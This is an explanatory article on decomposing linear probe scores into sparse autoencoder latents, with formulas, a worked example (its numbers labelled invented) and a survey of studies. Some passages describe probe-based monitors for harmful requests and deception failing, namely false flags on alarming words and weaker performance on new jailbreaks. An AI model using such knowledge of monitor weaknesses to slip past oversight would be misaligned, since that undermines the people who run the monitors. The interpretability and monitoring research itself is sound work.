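# Attributing a linear probe's score to sparse autoencoder latents

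## Probes, sparse latents and the question of what a probe reads

A linear probe is a classifier that takes the numbers a language model computes while processing a text and turns them into a score for some property of that text, such as whether a statement is true or a comment is toxic. Researchers fit probes to learn what a model represents internally, and some use them to monitor for harmful requests or deception. The score alone doesn't explain why the text received it. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the same numbers as a short list of active components, called latents, many of which a person can recognise. Researchers can use that list to split the score into parts and see which latents account for it.

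### Activations and probes

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer it holds one vector of numbers for each token, called the activation, or h. This vector has 2,304 numbers in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and 5,120 in Qwen3-14B, which has 40 layers. Every layer and every token has its own activation, so anyone who fits a probe has to choose which to use. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) uses the last token of the prompt, so that whatever the probe needs has already appeared in the text before it. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) instead has the model write up to 64 tokens in answer to a toxic prompt and averages the activations over the whole answer.

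The probe multiplies each number in h by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

s = w·h + b

The result s is the score. Comparing it with a threshold gives a yes or a no.

There are two common ways to find w. *A is for Absorption* (2024) defines a linear probe as a simple linear classifier on a network's hidden activations and names logistic regression as the typical way to fit one. Logistic regression converts each score into a probability, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and adjusts w and b until those probabilities agree with a set of labelled examples as closely as possible, normally with a penalty that keeps the weights small. The other recipe has no fitting loop at all. Average the activations of the positive examples, average those of the negative examples, and subtract:

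w = μ⁺ − μ⁻

In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) use this difference of class means for probes of toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness. They rescale w to length one and set the threshold halfway between the two classes' mean scores. Logistic regression can give quite a different direction from the same data because, unlike subtracting means, it accounts for how the coordinates of h vary together.

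A probe needs labelled examples to train on. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, the labels came from a separate toxicity classifier, and an answer counted as toxic if it scored 0.5 or more. A probe fitted to such labels can at best reproduce that classifier's outputs, including its mistakes.

### Why the weights explain so little

The obvious place to look for the reasons behind a score is w itself, and it is nearly useless. A probe on Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 weights. One can sort them and learn that coordinate 1,107, say, has the largest, but coordinate 1,107 of h has no plain meaning. The usual account of why, which *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) sets out, is that a model mostly adds vectors, scales them and projects them onto directions. A concept then corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and a direction generally runs through many coordinates at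 once. (The same work called the evidence for this picture slim at the time.)

The probe's w is also a direction, but it usually mixes several signals. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) describes the weight vector of a toxicity probe on GPT-2 as "an aggregate of all the relevant signals" for classifying an input as toxic. These may include signals for slurs, threats and general contempt, in proportions that can't be determined by looking at w.

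High accuracy is only limited evidence of what a probe reads, because it can result from how the data set was put together. Kantamneni and colleagues found that, in a data set of human and ChatGPT texts, the AI texts more often ended in a period and the human ones in a space. A probe on the last token can therefore do well on this data set by reading punctuation. When they ran their logistic-regression probe over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text, it was most active on punctuation.

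Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) report a more extreme case in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*. Their probe distinguished deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning tasks in Qwen3-14B with 100% accuracy. But each kind of reasoning came from its own benchmark, and a probe for the benchmark's name also reached 100%. When they removed from the activations everything that a linear model could predict from the benchmark, the number of answer options and the response length, accuracy fell to about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing. This drop does not fully support the claim in the paper's title. Because each benchmark had only one reasoning label, removing information about the benchmark also removed information about the label. The model might still represent kinds of reasoning somewhere, but the original 100% accuracy is not evidence that it does, since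 a probe could reach it by identifying the benchmark.

Probes for harmful requests are similarly misled by alarming words. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that such probes wrongly flagged 40 to 80% of harmless prompts with violent-sounding vocabulary, like "How to kill a Python process". *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports a lower rate, 29 to 42%, on an independent set of prompts that only sound harmful. Its probes also clearly outperformed a classifier that used only the words on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching. So the score reflects more than vocabulary, at least sometimes, but neither w nor the accuracy figure shows how much more.

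### Sparse autoencoders

What one would like is a different set of coordinates for h, in which each coordinate means something. Researchers try to get this by training a sparse autoencoder, SAE for short, on a large number of activations from one layer. It has two halves. The encoder multiplies h by a matrix, adds a constant and sets every negative result to zero:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

Each entry z_i of z is how strongly latent i is active on this input. (Many papers call latents "features".) A dictionary typically has 16,384 to 262,144 latents, according to Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) in *DECODE*, and typically fewer than 1% of them are above zero on any one input. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained autoencoders with up to 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4. The older method for producing this sparsity adds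 a penalty on the sum of the z_i during training. Gao and colleagues instead use TopK, which keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero.

The second half, the decoder, goes back the other way. Every latent has a fixed vector d_i of the same length as h, its decoder direction. The decoder multiplies each d_i by z_i, adds the results together and adds a constant vector b_dec. The sum comes out close to the original activation but does not match it, and the difference is the error:

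h = b_dec + Σ z_i d_i + error

The equation holds exactly because the error is defined as whatever the reconstruction leaves out. The size of the error varies. For a 16,384-latent SAE at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found an average cosine similarity of 0.89 between reconstruction and original, with a normalised squared error of 0.21. A probe fitted on h has access to both the reconstruction and the error.

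There is decent evidence that latents correspond to recognisable properties better than raw activation coordinates do. Gao and colleagues collected 61 binary classification tasks and, for each task, fitted a separate logistic regression on each latent and kept the best. On GPT-2, the best single latent did substantially better than the best single activation coordinate. They add that the test depends on strong assumptions about which properties a model would naturally represent.

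### Where the labels come from

Training identifies a latent only by its index, and a label is added afterwards, nearly always by a language model. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) uses a typical protocol. GPT-4 is shown five of the 20 web-text fragments, each 64 tokens long, on which the latent activates most strongly, along with the activation on each token, and is asked to explain when the latent fires. A language model then predicts the activations on text from the explanation alone, and the explanation is graded by how well the predictions agree with the real values. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) describes fuzzing, a check that takes less compute, in which a model sees passages with some tokens marked and judges whether every marked token fits the label.

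These labels can be wrong in several ways. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that identifies Italian places almost perfectly but was automatically labelled "names of researchers and scientific authors". Labels can also be too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which the explanation "stop" still scores highly. The strongest examples of a latent also often resemble one another, which biases the label towards their shared wording. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) therefore adds random examples from the latent's weaker activations.

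The grades are a weak safeguard. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied the text corpus, the random draw of examples, the model that writes the explanation and the phrasing, for SAEs on two language models. Together these choices changed the grades more than the type of SAE did. For three of the four grading methods, the ten best-graded latents under one random draw overlapped with the ten best under another about as much as expected by chance, or less. Fuzzing was unreliable under every variation. The study tested whether grades are repeatable, which is a weaker test than whether labels are correct. Kim and colleagues point out that different explainers often contradict one another about the same latent and that nothing outside the procedure can settle the dispute. A label is therefore a hypothesis about a latent, and it is worth checking against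 the texts behind it before anyone relies on it.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Suppose a toxicity probe responds to swear words, so it gives "that was a damn good film" a high score and a politely worded threat a low one. Asking what this probe reads could mean asking which latents produce its score, which latents carry information about toxicity, or which latents the model uses when it writes a reply. In this example, a latent for swearing produces the score. A latent for threats carries information about toxicity but may not contribute to the score at all. The model's reply could depend on either of these latents or on something else, such as a latent for film reviews.

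Once the probe and the SAE are fixed, each latent's contribution to the difference in score between the case being explained and a reference case is the probe's weight on that latent times the change in its activation. A latent with a huge weight therefore contributes nothing if its activation is the same in both cases, and a large change in activation can make a latent with a modest weight the main contributor.

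The swearing probe is realistic. Palit and colleagues fitted a toxicity probe on pairs of toxic sentences and their cleaned-up versions, and argued that this isolates harmful intent because the topic stays the same within a pair. The pairing does control for topic, but cleaning up a sentence presumably means removing the rude words, so the two classes differ mainly in rude words. Two transcoder units in the first layer carried most of the power to predict the probe's score. One fires on language that belittles people's mental capacity, and the other on strong expletives and slurs. (Transcoders are similar to SAEs, but they reconstruct the output of one of the model's components, whereas an SAE reconstructs the activation.) Palit and colleagues found these units by regressing the score on which units were present in a prompt. A unit can predict the score just by occurring alongside whatever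 produces it, so the finding is a strong hint about the source of the score but not quite a decomposition of it.

A latent can be tested for information about the property, independently of any probe, by using it alone as a classifier. By this test, the Italian latent with the wrong label is highly informative, giving a randomly chosen positive example a higher value than a randomly chosen negative one 98.9% of the time. Yet a probe may give such a latent a weight near zero if another latent already supplies the same information. A probe may also give a large weight to a latent that carries no information about the property by itself. Suppose latent A fires on insults and weakly on all informal writing, while latent B fires only on informal writing, which is equally common in toxic and harmless comments. Subtracting some of B from A improves the probe, so B gets a sizeable negative weight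 although it cannot separate toxic from harmless comments alone. In the sentiment probe of Palit and colleagues, the unit most useful for predicting the score appeared in 87 of 100 prompts and fired almost identically on positive and negative film reviews. It seems to mark the subject of the text and not whether the reviewer liked the film.

Examining the probe does not show which latents the model uses. Tiwari and colleagues ranked the latents of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct by how closely their decoder directions align with a truth probe, and again by how sensitive the model's own True-or-False answer is to them. The top 100 latents in each ranking had 12 in common. Chance would give fewer than one, so the rankings are related, but most latents that rank high for the probe do not rank high for the answer. Token position can explain part of the difference. A probe on the last token cannot detect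 latents that fire only earlier in the prompt, and *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) reports that this explains nearly all the cases in which a probe assigned a latent no effect but an intervention on the model found one.

Palit and colleagues also ablated about 190 units that mattered for the toxicity probe but not for the next token, removing their contribution to the computation to see what changed. The average probe score fell from 102.5 to 41.3, and the model's top choice for the next token stayed the same in every prompt. The separation was less clean for truthfulness, where a quarter of the next tokens changed. These tests looked only at the next token, so they would have missed a difference that appeared only later in the reply.

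## Computing each latent's contribution

A linear probe's score is a sum, so finding which latents produce it takes only arithmetic. The difference between two scores is also a sum, with one term for each latent. The calculation depends on whether the probe takes latents or activations as input.

### Probes on latents

Kantamneni and colleagues fit a probe on latents in two stages. They run every training prompt through the SAE's encoder and keep only the latents whose average activation differs most between positive and negative prompts, on the hypothesis that a small number of latents encodes the concept. Then they fit the probe on the latents they kept. Its score is

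s = Σ v_i z_i + b

where v_i is the weight on latent i, and any latent they left out has a weight of zero. Now take a text whose score needs explaining (the case) and a reference text to compare it with. Subtracting one score from the other gives

score gap = Σ v_i z_i(case) − Σ v_i z_i(reference) = Σ v_i Δz_i

The constant b is the same in both scores, so it cancels. Each term v_i Δz_i is the contribution of latent i, and the contributions sum exactly to the gap. This holds however well the SAE reconstructs the activation, because this probe doesn't use the reconstruction.

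People often standardise a probe's inputs before fitting it, by subtracting each latent's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The fitted weight then applies to the standardised latent, and dividing that weight by the latent's standard deviation gives the v_i in the formula. The subtracted mean cancels, as b does.

### Probes on activations

A probe trained on the activation h has no weights on latents, so one has to derive them. Substituting the SAE's equation for h into the formula for the score gives

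s = w·h + b = (b + w·b_dec) + Σ (w·d_i) z_i + w·error

The part in brackets is the same for every text, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from another:

score gap = Σ (w·d_i) Δz_i + w·Δerror

Here w·d_i takes the place of v_i. The score rises by this amount when latent i becomes one unit more active and nothing else in h changes. Tiwari and colleagues use the same product but leave out the error, so they write the score as only approximately equal to the sum over latents. The equation is exact when the error is included.

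*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) includes a case in which theory predicts these weights. It fits a probe that predicts the squared length of an SAE's reconstruction from the reconstruction itself. If the decoder directions are almost perpendicular to one another, w·d_i should be close to latent i's average activation, as it was for an SAE with about 131,000 latents.

The error term, w·Δerror, is a single number, and the SAE provides no way to divide it among the latents. It can make up most of the gap, as it did when Tiwari and colleagues tried a probe for cheating in code.

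The weight w·d_i also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Doubling the length of d_i and halving z_i would double the weight without changing the SAE's reconstruction. The contribution would stay the same, because the change in activation would halve. So anyone who rescales the decoder directions to length one before computing the weights has to rescale the activations to match. Tiwari and colleagues use the original directions when they combine weights with activations.

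Both formulas also work for averages. To explain why toxic comments score higher than harmless ones on average, we can replace each Δz_i with the difference between the two groups' mean latent activations. Each text must be encoded before averaging, because the encoder sets negative values to zero. Suppose a latent's value before that step is +2 on one text and −2 on another. Its activations are then 2 and 0, with a mean of 1. Averaging the model's activations on the two texts first and encoding the result would give 0.

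### Scores and probabilities

The sum is exact for scores but not for probabilities. Probability is a nonlinear function of the score, so the same contribution can change it by very different amounts. Raising the score by 2.5 takes the probability from 0.22 to 0.78 if the reference score is −1.25, but only from 0.88 to 0.99 if the reference score is 2.

There is also no single natural way to divide a change in probability among latents, because each latent's share depends on the order in which the contributions are added. Suppose that the reference has a score of 0, one latent contributes 1.60 and everything else contributes 0.90. The latent adds 1.60 to the score whether it is added first or last. But it raises the probability by 33 percentage points if added first, from 0.50 to 0.83, and by 21 points if added last, from 0.71 to 0.92.

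For a probe fitted by logistic regression, odds are a reasonable compromise. The score is the logarithm of the odds, so a contribution of 1.60 multiplies the odds by e^1.60, or about 5, regardless of the other latents' contributions. This conversion doesn't work for a probe made by subtracting class means, because its score has no fixed relation to a probability unless someone calibrates it.

### The procedure and a worked example

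The computation takes five steps.

1. Run the SAE's encoder on each text's activation separately, at the layer and token position that the probe uses. For a comparison between groups, average the latents within each group afterwards.
2. Subtract each latent's value in the reference from its value in the case to be explained. This gives Δz_i.
3. Multiply each Δz_i by the latent's weight, which is v_i for a probe on latents and w·d_i for a probe on activations.
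4. Sort the contributions by absolute size and keep their signs.
5. Report the sum of all the contributions and, for a probe on activations, the error term. Check that together they equal the score gap.

The check in step 5 is useful only if the error term is computed directly from the SAE's reconstruction errors. Each text's error is h minus the SAE's reconstruction of h, and the error term is w multiplied by the difference between the two texts' errors. If one instead defines the error term as the part of the score difference that the latents don't account for, the total always matches, even when a bug has loaded the SAE for the wrong layer.

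This example, with invented numbers and labels, uses a toxicity probe trained on activations and an SAE with only four latents that matter. The gap to explain is 2.50, the mean score of toxic comments minus the mean score of harmless ones.

| Latent | Weight | Mean, toxic | Mean, harmless | Change | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Insults | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | +0.8 | +1.60 |
| 2. Addressing the reader as "you" | 0.1 | 4.5 | 3.0 | +1.5 | +0.15 |
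| 3. Thanks and praise | −1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.4 | +0.40 |
| 4. One rare slur | 3.0 | 0.05 | 0.03 | +0.02 | +0.06 |
| Sum over latents | | | | | 2.21 |
| Error term | | | | | 0.29 |
| Score gap | | | | | 2.50 |

The latent for insults accounts for 1.60 of the 2.50, although it has neither the largest weight nor the largest change. The latent for the rare slur has the largest weight, and a single comment containing the slur could get a very high score. But the slur hardly ever appears, so its latent contributes almost nothing to the difference between the averages. The latent for "you" changes most, but its weight is close to zero.

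The latent for thanks and praise has a negative weight, so it lowers the score when it is active. Toxic comments contain less thanks and praise than harmless ones, so the latent is less active on them, which raises their score by 0.40 relative to harmless comments. This is the second-largest contribution, and someone who looked only at the latents active on toxic comments would miss it.

Ranking latents by weight alone is unreliable on real probes too. Tiwari and colleagues compared the 16 latents whose directions align best with their truth probe with 16 that they chose by taking activations into account. To choose the second set, they gave every latent a multiplier between 0 and 1 and trained the multipliers to reproduce the probe's score, with a penalty for using many latents. Only three latents appeared in both sets. Their method reproduces the score rather than a gap between two groups,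 so it differs from the calculation in the table, but the result suggests that the latents with the largest weights may include few of those that supply the score.

### Why encoding the difference goes wrong

Running the encoder once on w, or on the difference between two activations, Δh, produces a plausible-looking but mostly wrong list of latents. The encoder can take either vector as input because both have the same number of entries as h.

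Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, tested this shortcut on steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. They computed each vector by averaging the difference in activations over pairs of prompts. Difference-of-means probes are computed the same way, so the results are directly relevant to them. The main example used 290 multiple-choice questions about whether the model would accept changes to itself. Each question appeared once with the accepting answer and once with the other answer. The model was instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B, and the SAE had 16,384 latents.

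As a control, Mayne and colleagues encoded a vector of zeros. It contains no information, so a sound decomposition would have no active latents, but the encoder gave latent 4888 an activation of 89.06 and latent 15603 an activation of 35.94. These two latents were also the most active for the steering vector, at 95.04 and 36.34, and the two vectors shared four of their top five latents. The same two latents had the highest activations for steering vectors for six other behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal.

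The cause is the encoder's constant, b_enc. A steering vector is much shorter than an ordinary activation, so the constant largely determines the result. Scaling the vector up to a normal length doesn't fix this, because ordinary activations share a component that is present whatever the text is about. For latent 4888 this component is strongly negative, and the encoder adds 86.20 to offset it, which keeps the latent near zero on most texts. Subtracting one activation from another removes the shared component, but the encoder still adds the 86.20. There is also no reason to expect a w from logistic regression to contain the right amount of the shared component, since w is not an activation either.

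The encoder also sets every latent with a negative change to 0. Of the latents active on either kind of prompt, 51.2% were more active on the negative prompts, so their true change is negative. Negative changes were common across behaviours. In each of the seven data sets, between 44 and 58 of the 100 latents with the largest average change had a negative change. In the toxicity example, the latent for thanks and praise would be missing from the list.

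Sometimes the encoder activates a different latent in place of a lost one. Latent 14004 was active on the negative prompts but not on the positive ones. Its direction is nearly opposite to that of latent 3517 (cosine similarity −0.82), so a vector pointing away from 14004 points towards 3517. The encoder therefore activated latent 3517, although that latent rarely fires on either kind of prompt. A reader of the list of active latents would then interpret one that had almost no part in the difference between the prompts.

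Encoding the two sides separately and then subtracting avoids both problems, because the encoder gets only real activations and the subtraction can produce negative values. Mayne and colleagues proposed this for steering vectors but left testing it to future work. They cautioned that each of the two encodings adds its own SAE error. For a probe's score, the error term at least includes the net effect of the two errors.

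Conmy and Nanda had already tried something similar in Google DeepMind's *[Full Post] Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*. They took a steering vector built from "I talk about weddings constantly" and "I do not talk about weddings constantly", passed each prompt's activations through an SAE for GPT-2 XL and subtracted one reconstruction from the other. The resulting vector steered somewhat worse than the original at medium strengths and slightly better at low and high ones. They also found that a vector using only the top latents from the positive prompt improved drastically when they added three to five latents that were active only on the negative prompt. Although these experiments tested steering rather than a probe's score, they suggest that separate encoding keeps much of the information, and that some of it lies in latents active only on the reference side.

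### Regressing the direction on decoder directions

Another way round the encoder is to look for a few decoder directions that add up to something close to w:

w ≈ Σ a_i d_i

This is a regression with w as the target and the decoder directions as the predictors, and most of the coefficients a_i have to be zero. The idea comes from separating an SAE's decoder, which is a dictionary of directions, from its encoder, which is one fairly weak method of choosing coefficients for them. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) keeps the decoder and replaces the encoder with gradient pursuit, an algorithm that Blumensath and Davies described in 2008.

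Gradient pursuit starts with no directions selected. At each step it computes the remainder, which is w minus the current combination, and selects the direction with the largest dot product with the remainder. Then it adjusts the coefficients of all the selected directions together, using the step length that most reduces the squared error. It stops after a set number of steps.

A simpler method, matching pursuit, sets each direction's coefficient when it selects that direction and doesn't revise it. Because decoder directions overlap, adding one changes the best coefficients for others, so the earlier coefficients are no longer the best fit. Orthogonal matching pursuit refits all the coefficients by least squares at every step. According to Google DeepMind, gradient pursuit approximates this refit with operations that run fast on graphics processors.

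The published code needs a change before it can be used on w. It uses only positive dot products and sets negative coefficients to zero, which makes sense for an ordinary activation but would bring back the problem of lost negatives. The classical version allows either sign, but as Mayne and colleagues point out, regression can't always distinguish a negative amount of one latent from a positive amount of a latent that points the opposite way. For example, "less of 14004" and "more of 3517" look much alike from w alone. Encoding real texts resolves this ambiguity because it records which of the two latents was active.

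Regression and separate encoding can identify the same latents. *SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors* used gradient pursuit to find two latents that approximate a refusal direction in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. Encoding harmful and harmless prompts separately and subtracting their average latent activations ranked the same two latents highest. For sycophancy, three latents gave a weaker steering vector than the original in Phi-3 Mini, and no sparse combination of latents reproduced the effect at all in Google's Gemma models.

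The regression coefficients a_i differ from the weights v_i, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose two latents have directions d_1 = (1, 0) and d_2 = (0.6, 0.8), and the probe is w = (1, 0). Regression reconstructs w exactly with a_1 = 1 and a_2 = 0. But the weight of latent 2 is w·d_2 = 0.6, so if latent 2 becomes one unit more active and latent 1 doesn't change, the score rises by 0.6. Treating a_2 as the weight would lead someone to conclude that latent 2 has no effect on this probe. The coefficients and weights are equal only if the decoder directions are perpendicular and of length one, which is impossible in a dictionary with many more directions than dimensions.

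Regression is therefore better suited to testing whether the dictionary covers the probe's direction at all. *Line of Sight* (2025) uses it this way for concepts in models that process both images and text. It fits the coefficients by gradient descent, rewarding a close match in direction and penalising the number of latents. If a few latents are enough to match the direction, the dictionary represents the concept compactly. Explaining why one text scored higher than another still requires v_i and Δz_i.

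The same algorithm can also replace the encoder on ordinary activations, and this reveals a weakness in the whole calculation. The equation for the score gap is exact for any values of z_i whatever, because the error is defined as the remainder. Two methods of choosing z_i can thus give different contributions, and both will pass the check in step 5. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) describes the encoder as a one-pass approximation to a harder problem, which is to minimise

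½‖h − Σ z_i d_i‖² + λ Σ |z_i|

where λ sets how strongly to favour sparse solutions. If the approximation picks the wrong latents, the attribution is wrong even when the reconstruction is good.

How much this matters depends on how active the latent is. For one latent that Google DeepMind examined, gradient pursuit and the encoder agreed closely when the latent was strongly active and barely at all when it was weakly active. It isn't clear whether weak activations are noise or whether the two methods detect real but faint signals differently. Either way, a contribution from a large change in activation is safer to rely on than an equally large one from a tiny change and a large weight.

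### Older forms of the same sum

Economists have used this arithmetic since the 1970s to study wage gaps. In 1973 Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder each published a way of splitting the difference in average pay between two groups, and the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa had described a related method for rates in 1955. One fits a separate regression of wages on characteristics such as schooling for groups A and B. Leaving aside the regressions' constants, the gap in mean pay is then

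β_A·(X̄_A − X̄_B) + (β_A − β_B)·X̄_B

where X̄ holds a group's average characteristics and β its regression coefficients. The first part is the pay difference that goes with different characteristics. If group A has two more years of schooling on average and each year adds 1 dollar an hour, schooling accounts for 2 dollars. The second part comes from the groups' different returns on the same characteristics.

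A single probe applies the same weights to every text, so the second part is zero and only Σ v_i Δz_i remains. The second part returns when comparing scores from two different probes, such as those from before and after retraining. Economists caution against treating the whole unexplained part of a wage gap as discrimination, since it may reflect characteristics missing from the data. Similarly, a large error term shows that the list of latents is incomplete, but it doesn't identify what is missing.

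Shapley values, a method from game theory that is now common in machine learning, lead to the same formula. They divide a model's output among its inputs by revealing the inputs one at a time, recording how much each changes the expected output, and averaging over every possible order. For a linear model with independent inputs, *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) proves that the Shapley value of input j is

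β_j (x_j − E[x_j])

or the weight times the difference between the input and its average. That is a latent's contribution when the reference is the average text. The order doesn't matter because revealing an independent input to a linear model changes the expected output by the same amount each time.

Latents are not independent, and there are several kinds of Shapley value for dependent inputs. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) compares them on linear models. The conditional kind accounts for how knowing one input changes what to expect of the others, so correlated inputs share the credit. In one example, an input with a weight of zero gets as much credit as an input the model uses. That may be reasonable for learning which inputs are informative, but it is misleading for finding out what produced a score. v_i Δz_i avoids this problem because a latent with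 zero weight always contributes zero. Shapley values can also divide a change in probability or in the yes-or-no decision. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) derives the values for log-odds, probabilities and decisions separately and finds that they differ, so anyone reporting an attribution has to say which output it divides.

The most similar method inside language models decomposes logits, the scores a model gives to each possible next token. A logit is also a dot product, between the vector entering the model's output layer and a fixed vector for the token. In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) train an SAE on the tokens' fixed vectors and use it to explain why one token scores higher than another. On the prompt "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a", Qwen3.5-2B scores "bug" 20.37 higher than "insect". The latents contribute 20.43 to this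 difference, with the largest contributions coming from several latents for software defects, and the residual contributes −0.06. The constant cancels here too, because it is the same for both tokens.

Their method splits w, the direction that produces the score, while the contributions in this section split the activation. Both give an exact sum, but they can assign the score to different latents. In the example with two directions, where only latent 2 changed, splitting the activation assigns the rise of 0.6 to latent 2. Splitting w assigns it to latent 1, because w consists entirely of d_1. Splitting the activation is better for explaining a probe with an SAE trained on activations, because it assigns the change in score to the latents that changed between the texts.

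The residual for "bug" is also unusually small. Over 8,009 logit differences in six models, He and colleagues found that without the residual, the latents missed the true difference by a median of 10.1% and favoured the wrong token in 7.4% of cases.

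## Choosing the probe and checking how much of its score the latents carry

Attributing the score of a probe fitted on activations leaves an error term that may be large. Fitting a probe on latents instead avoids the error term, but it produces a new classifier, whose attribution doesn't explain the scores of any other probe.

### An existing probe or a new one

Suppose a company already uses a probe on activations to flag harmful requests, and someone asks why it flagged a particular one. The answer has to come from that probe's weights, even though the part of the score that comes from the autoencoder's reconstruction error stays unexplained. A second probe, trained on latents with the same labels, might well flag the same request, but it could do so because of different latents, so even a complete explanation of its score would not explain the original flag.

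Fitting a probe on latents suits the separate question of which latents are enough to tell two kinds of text apart. It also makes sense when no probe exists yet and the people building one would accept some loss of accuracy to get a monitor whose score divides completely among latents.

Some people fit a probe on latents and then turn it back into a direction in activation space. In an example from the post *making linear probes interpretable*, a probe kept 82 of about 16,000 latents and reached 88.5% accuracy on validation data. The post then combines the decoder directions of those latents, each multiplied by its weight:

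u = Σ v_i d_i

Applying u to h gives a third classifier. Its weight on latent j is u·d_j, which usually differs from v_j because decoder directions overlap, and its score also includes u·error. In the earlier example with two directions, a latent probe with weights 1 and 0 gives u = (1, 0), whose weight on the second latent is 0.6 instead of 0.

The strength of logistic regression's penalty on large weights also affects which latents rank highest. When Tiwari and colleagues varied it for a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, training accuracy stayed between 98% and 100%, but the ranking changed. Of the 30 latents ranked highest with no penalty, about 23 stayed in the top 30 under a weak penalty, 18 under a stronger one and only 4 under the strongest. They therefore switched to a truth direction that has no such setting.

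For a probe already in use, the penalty is part of its history and there is nothing to choose. For a new probe, it is worth fitting at several strengths and trusting only the latents that stay near the top. (Tiwari and colleagues ranked latents by weight alone. A ranking by contribution could be more stable or less.)

### What fitting on latents costs in accuracy

Kantamneni and colleagues compared probes trained on latents with probes trained on activations across 113 yes-or-no tasks, from spotting front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence implies another. They used layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and repeated the core results on Llama-3.1-8B. Each latent probe used the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the classes. They tried five methods for the activation probes, including logistic regression, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

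They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. For each task, they picked the method with the best AUC on validation data and recorded its AUC on test data. They did this twice, first choosing among only the activation methods and then with the latent probes added. If latent probes add something, the test AUC should be higher the second time.

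It wasn't. With balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, a latent probe won the selection on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test AUC fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues found this unsurprising, since a probe with plenty of good data needs little help. So they made the data worse. They cut the training set to as few as two examples, varied the share of positives from 5% to 95%, and flipped up to half of the labels. Latent probes brought no meaningful improvement on average at any setting. (For flipped labels they compared one latent probe directly with logistic regression, because noisy validation labels are a poor way to pick a winner.)

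Latent probes often did worse than logistic regression when the test texts differed from the training texts. One task was to detect the phrase "living room" in a text. A single latent had an AUC of 0.99 on the English prompts but 0.64 after translation into French, because it doesn't fire on the French phrase at all. When Kantamneni and colleagues dropped latents whose labels a language model judged irrelevant, the AUC on translated prompts rose by only 0.024; the main problem was that the relevant latent was narrower than the concept.

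Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) point out in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* that choosing latents by the raw difference in average activation has a weakness, because latents have different scales. A latent whose average rises from 40 to 42 ranks above one whose average rises from 0 to 1, even if the first varies so much within each class that it barely separates them. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) avoids this by selecting latents by how much information their firing gives about the label, regardless of how strongly they fire. It also includes a control, a probe on 20 active latents picked at random. If the random latents classify nearly as well as the selected ones, the names of the selected ones explain very little.

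In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a more demanding test, using harmful requests to the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B. They attached jailbreaks, wordings meant to get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. Their 4,046 training prompts included four jailbreaks and harmless uses of alarming text, such as a request to count the words in it. A second test set of 3,850 prompts came from other data sets, with two new jailbreaks and new harmless uses.

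The probe on activations had an AUC of about 0.999 even on this second set. No single latent could fit the training data well. A probe on about 20 latents fit it and was nearly perfect on ordinary test prompts, but it did worse than the activation probe on the new jailbreaks. Smith and colleagues had predicted it would do better, reasoning that a probe limited to a few meaningful latents would be less able to pick up accidental patterns. Training the SAE further on chat data closed about half the gap.

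Sam Marks replied that such experiments don't test whether SAEs decompose activations well. Even if an SAE did this perfectly, he argued, sparse probes on its latents might not generalise much better than ordinary probes. He thought the experiments tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, which isn't a claim about SAEs. He would consider it a fair test if a person used their understanding of the latents to choose which ones the probe may use. A member of the Google DeepMind team answered that a slightly worse result would have been fine, but a large gap suggests the SAE missed the right concepts, or that harmful intent isn't a single concept in the model.

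For attribution, the objection is largely right. Explaining an existing probe uses every active latent, so the failure of a 20-latent probe is weak evidence about how good the explanation will be. But Smith and colleagues also fitted a probe to the SAE's full reconstructions, with no limit on the number of latents, and the objection doesn't apply to that probe. Its AUC was 0.0018 lower than the activation probe's on ordinary test prompts and 0.048 lower on the shifted ones. With the SAE they had trained further on chat data, the gap on shifted prompts was 0.039. The reconstructions therefore lacked some information relevant to harmful intent, and the loss mattered more on unfamiliar prompts.

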